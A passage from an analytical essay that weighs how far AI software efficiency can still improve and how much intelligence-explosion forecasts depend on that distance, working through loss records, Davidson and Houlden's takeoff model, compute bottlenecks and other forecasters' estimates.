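| Longer inputs | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but he gives no figure |
| Fitting the software to the chips | Using a larger share of a chip's peak speed | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version |
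| Data | Text written by experts or by other models | Important, but he gives no figure |
| New abilities | Reasoning, handling images | Efficiency is the wrong measure |

The third category has a clear ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. It is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the added complexity reduces this to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they might report a 1.5-fold gain in software. But the company has already counted the extra chips at their full value, so this gain only restores the original efficiency.

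Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He attributes the roughly 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Software alone accounts for a 100-fold saving, or about 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment and far below Epoch's estimate of tenfold a year for current progress. Larger runs, later stages of training and a recent acceleration could all contribute to the difference.

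From this history, Byrnes tentatively concludes that machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing a given thing with the data and hardware they have. The opposing view is that thousands of person-years of work can uncover many improvements that add up to several orders of magnitude. Byrnes excludes paradigm shifts, in which researchers start doing something different. He could therefore protect his claim from almost any evidence by calling each large improvement a new paradigm. The claim would be easier to test if he specified in advance which changes count as paradigm shifts. Magic's 50-fold gain would be evidence against it if most of the gain came from a better learning algorithm, but not if it came from better data.

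### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

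Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but would take less than one at the new rate.

The long slow period shows that progress can slow without being near a limit. A forecaster who took the nearly flat losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 as evidence that pretraining was close to its limit would have been proved wrong within months.

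The rapid fall doesn't show how much room is left either. The table shows how much effective compute a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents for different values of the irreducible loss, if the rest of the loss shrinks as a power of compute. It uses two exponents that Gundlach and colleagues report from experiments on other text.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss left at 0.76 | Growth in effective compute (exponent 0.154) | Growth in effective compute (exponent 0.093) |
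|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 6-fold | 21-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 19-fold | 130-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 270-fold | 10,000-fold |

The same fall could therefore be a modest advance that leaves plenty of room or an enormous one that removed more than half of the remaining loss. Effective compute also grows with larger training runs, so even knowing which row is correct wouldn't tell us how much the software had improved.

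The measurements may be misleading, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes the sample of code is small. Measuring loss on code could also skew the results. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the proportion of code in the training data. If OpenAI increased that proportion in 2026, loss on code could have fallen much faster than loss on other text.

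### Why did loss start falling faster?

If the break is real, it has at least three possible explanations. AI systems may have started to speed up OpenAI's research. The company may have released two years of delayed work at once. Or it may have trained much larger models.

AI-assisted research is the most important possibility for takeoff, but the public evidence is thin. METR's evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain even with the confidential evidence the evaluators saw there. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If he expects the burst in the future, AI-made discoveries may not be the main cause of a break in February 2026, though AI could already have helped by writing code and running experiments.

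gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the other two explanations together should be the default. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it also had unused room to train larger models. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually think takes three or four months.

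Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by 0.044, while nine months at the new rate lower it by about 0.12. This seems to count against the backlog as an explanation for the faster progress, but the old rate may greatly understate what the delayed research was worth, because it includes the years when pretraining had stalled.

Comparing companies could help, because OpenAI's delays wouldn't have held back Anthropic. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both, as all three explanations predict, so the dates of any sudden changes are more informative. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, companies with similarly capable models should speed up at about the same time.

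Capability scores have not followed that pattern. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup came around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI coding assistants were much weaker. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of training later, though many people attributed its speedup to coding assistants. This evidence is about capability scores, not pretraining loss, but it shows how easily people can credit AI with an acceleration that has another plausible cause.

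Biologists have a similar problem when the plants in a meadow start to flower earlier. Selection may have changed the plants' genes, or the same genes may be responding to warmer springs. Researchers can test this by growing seeds stored from before the change beside new seeds in the same greenhouse. If the plants from the new seeds still flower earlier, their genes have probably changed. Patel and Han's experiment similarly compares old and new recipes on the same data with the same computation.

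OpenAI could distinguish between the three explanations by publishing more data. Raschka has asked for the graph with training computation on the horizontal axis. Records of when researchers made each improvement, and how much AI contributed, would also help.

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training computation | Dates of the main improvements | Loss after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | New models fall below the old curve | Mostly 2026, with large contributions from AI | Keeps falling quickly |
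| Delayed work | New models fall below the old curve | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | Slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on one curve | No major improvements needed | Depends on how fast training runs grow |

What caused the fall in OpenAI's loss matters for estimating headroom as well as the speed of research. If OpenAI only trained larger models, the fall doesn't show that its earlier software was inefficient. But if better software caused the fall, the older methods were further from optimal than their flat record suggested. This is true whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

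Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a test to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs, because he is concerned that scale-dependent gains could inflate estimates of r. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company would probably report an efficiency gain of about 3.3. Davidson wants the company to also train a model using the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5. In this example, the best possible algorithms are therefore at least 2.5 times as efficient as the 2025 algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP, and at least 3.3 times as efficient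 at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

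## How much do takeoff forecasts depend on the distance to the limits?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Their takeoff forecast depends on this estimate, but also on how much AI speeds up research at first, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and how well many researchers can work in parallel. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand, so we can see how much the forecast depends on the distance to the limit, D.

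### How the model works

Davidson and Houlden start from a standard equation in the economics of research. If S is the level of software, it improves at the rate

dS/dt = aR^λ S^(1−β), where R = L^α C^(1−α).

R is the research input, which combines research labour L with computing power C for experiments, and a is a constant. λ is below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

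Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour, so L grows in proportion to S. If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λα is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λα/β

is above 1. With the median values, r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. It is also the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research labour doubles, so forecasters can estimate it from the history of research.

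*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates r with a simplified model that ignores duplicated work and the need for experiments. If the first doubling of software takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when r is 0.7, but 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days when r is 3. Duplicated work and scarce computing power make these changes much smaller. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

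If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls in a straight line as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. After x OOMs of progress,

r(x) = r₀(1 − x/D),

where r₀ is the starting value. Progress stops accelerating when r(x) has fallen to 1, which happens after

x = D(1 − 1/r₀)

We can calculate the fastest pace as a multiple of the initial pace by adding up the acceleration until the pace peaks. That multiple is 10^(0.3D(1 − 1/r₀ − (ln r₀)/r₀)), where 0.3 is the median value of λα.

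| Starting r | D in OOMs | OOMs before progress stops accelerating | Fastest pace, compared with the initial pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Any | None | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.06 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 1.8 | 1.12 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 2.7 | 1.18 |
| 3.6 | 6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 3.6 | 11 | 7.9 | 16 |
| 3.6 | 16 | 11.6 | 57 |

In the last column, an OOM of software counts as an OOM of research labour. Davidson and Houlden think an OOM of training efficiency is worth about two OOMs of labour, because it makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. Using their estimate would square each figure in the column.

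Whether there is an explosion depends on r, and the distance to the limit, D, mainly affects how large it is. If r starts below 1, progress never accelerates, however distant the limit is. If r starts at 1.2, moving the limit from 6 to 16 OOMs away raises the peak pace of progress by only about a tenth. If r starts at 3.6, the same move raises it 12-fold.

The straight-line decline in r is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until the last of the 11 OOMs, the pace would roughly triple instead of rising by 12%. The shape of the decline can therefore matter more than D.

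### What the headline results depend on

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| D in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress (three orders of magnitude) within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten years of progress in that time.

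A model in which the pace never changed after the initial speed-up would give nearly the same headline figures. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, and they hold computing power fixed. Making three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires it to improve 20 times as fast. The initial speed-up is drawn from the range in the table, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so it has a 60% chance of exceeding six and about a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The match is partly luck, because the runs that accelerate happen to offset those that slow down.

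The distance to the limits, D, matters more for the ten-year result. In 40% of the runs, D is less than ten orders of magnitude, which makes ten years of progress impossible at any speed. The probability is 18% across all runs, but it would be about 30% if we knew that D was at least ten orders of magnitude, and zero if we knew it was smaller.

One of the paper's variants starts from today's AI, when less of the easy progress has been made, so Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and the range of D to 9–19 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress in one year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%.

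Some of their colleagues doubt that D is so large. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research group where Davidson works, James Tillman questions the part of the estimate that treats the brain as undertrained. That part implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The estimate's middle guess for the gain from fixing the undertraining is three OOMs. Removing it would lower D from 11 to 8, which would rule out ten years of progress but make little difference to the chance of three years.

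### How forecasters estimate r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson consider Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision the most relevant. Epoch measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but for two of them the 90% range includes values below 1.

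Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4 and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing, so researchers can't look for methods that work only at new sizes | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

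Each adjustment involves judgement, and some are larger than the difference between the final value of r and 1. When Davidson and Houlden counted only improvements in the efficiency of running AI, they estimated r at about 1 to 2.

The final adjustment to r also depends on the distance to the limit. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limit and would improve by three before AI took over the research, so they reduced r by 30%. But their main model has 11 OOMs left after that improvement, which implies a starting distance of 14 and an r of about 1.3. If the starting distance were only seven, r would be slightly below 1 by the time AI took over. The distance to the limit can therefore affect whether there is an explosion at all, because it changes the estimate of r.

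### Could computing power run out first?

Ege Erdil, one of the winners of the prize for criticising Cannell's work, and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. The main reason for such doubts is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments.

In Davidson and Houlden's formula for R, extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. ASARA, as they define it, multiplies research labour by 900 (30 × 30). With α at 0.5, this multiplies R by 30. Economists often use a more general formula,

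R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L and C both equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, neither input is much use without the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so R can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | R with 900 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Davidson and Houlden) | 30 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

If ρ is −0.2, unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could make progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. Sceptics have also used −0.4, which is close to an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing.

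In both cases, progress would start to slow as soon as AI took over. With 900 times the labour, a further 1% increase in labour raises R by about 0.2% if ρ is −0.2, and by 0.06% if ρ is −0.4. Both gains are smaller than the added difficulty, because with β at 0.25, improving software by 1% makes the next improvement 0.25% harder. Software would then approach its limit slowly, and a more distant limit would add little to the takeoff.

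One reply is that computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If labour and computing power were such poor substitutes, a shortage of researchers should have made extra chips nearly useless, yet companies kept buying them. A sceptic can answer that the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs is what matters. That number has grown much less, because the training runs have grown too.

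Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how far the companies shifted from staff to chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. This elasticity is above 1 if ρ is positive and below 1 if ρ is negative. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured total computing power and −0.10 when they measured near-frontier experiments. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

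These results support opposite forecasts, and the data are too weak to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem because the test is supposed to measure how much that number matters.

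Davidson and Houlden also imagine an AI company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If we expect it to progress far more slowly, perhaps we should expect a large gain from the opposite change. But the formula with ρ at −0.4 already implies that this company would be almost 190 times slower, while 900 times more labour would make it only 4.8 times faster. This asymmetry isn't absurd, because companies try to balance their spending on staff and chips, and a balanced company slows down a lot if either becomes scarce.

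### Do larger training runs inflate r?

Epoch AI objects that estimates of r credit researchers with gains that came from using scale-dependent methods, such as the transformer, in larger training runs. During a software intelligence explosion, the runs would stop growing, so r would be lower than the historical figures suggest. Discovery might also be harder, since the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test, according to a review by University of Chicago researchers described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

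Epoch's reviewer also found a reason to raise r. Earlier estimates of r were based on software efficiency growing threefold a year. The reviewer estimates tenfold growth, which would roughly double r if growth in research effort were unchanged from those estimates. After both corrections, the reviewer considers an explosion less likely than before and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

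In a November 2026 reply to this kind of objection, Davidson agrees that larger runs inflate r but thinks the effect is probably small. The bias depends on how much training runs grow between when researchers discover a method and when they measure its benefit. In one invented example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at first and a 4-fold gain after runs have grown 1,000-fold. Davidson thinks companies usually compare models only a few months apart, so their figures would include little of that growth.

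Even a small bias matters when r is close to 1. In Davidson's example of a company that measures a gain of 3.3 instead of 2.5, correcting for the larger training run lowers r by 24%, because growth rates depend on the logarithms of these numbers. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. But the correction doesn't apply to Davidson and Houlden's estimate, because they already reduced r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for training runs of a fixed size.

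Davidson and Houlden's reduction agrees well with a later calculation in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress with and without larger training runs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when runs grew as they did historically, but only every 13 months when the calculation held them at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That slowdown would multiply r by 0.54, close to Davidson and Houlden's 0.56. But nearly all the progress at a fixed size came from the switch to transformers, so this is weak evidence about future discoveries.

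The note adds that the effect could also work the other way, because larger training runs may let researchers discover methods that nobody could have noticed in smaller ones. If companies keep buying chips for several more years, a software intelligence explosion could begin with a large stock of undiscovered methods. Past progress at smaller sizes would then be a poor guide to either r or D.

### Forecasts without an estimate of D

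Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation if r stays at its historical level and no other bottleneck appears. They leave out computing power and use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace reaches ten times its initial level after about 8.5 doublings, or 2.6 orders of magnitude.

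They don't estimate D, though they note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. If r falls in a straight line, as Davidson and Houlden assume, then with their median D of 11 OOMs, progress would become only 4.6 times as fast before it started to slow. It would become ten times as fast only if D were about 17 OOMs, slightly above the top of their range. The tenfold figure therefore requires either a very distant limit or an r that stays high until software gets much closer to it.

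*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that other models combine. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while if only capability improves, there are too few AI researchers to spread across the tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

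Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 on efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 on capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability figure draws on METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. The most important uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

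Tadepalli's forecast doesn't require an estimate of D, the distance to the limits, because Tadepalli assumes that returns never change and that software improves forever. The 49% is therefore the chance that progress would keep accelerating if there were no limit. It doesn't show whether an explosion would end after one order of magnitude of improvement or ten.

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* relies instead on a judgement of how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, then allows for the speed-up from AI researchers. If people needed ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast, for example, the work would take six months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast. The scenario's method avoids calculating D, but it still assumes that superhuman AI is possible with the chips available during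 the takeoff, whereas people working for ten years could also count on better chips.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time from one generation of AI to the next shrinks towards zero. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten that time any further. If each generation takes at least three months and improves software by one order of magnitude, reaching a limit 11 orders of magnitude away would take at least 33 months. To get there in one year, each generation would have to improve software by almost three orders of magnitude.

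Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which developers use some of the software gains to shorten training runs, and the headline probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. But that version has no minimum length for training runs, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers reached one.
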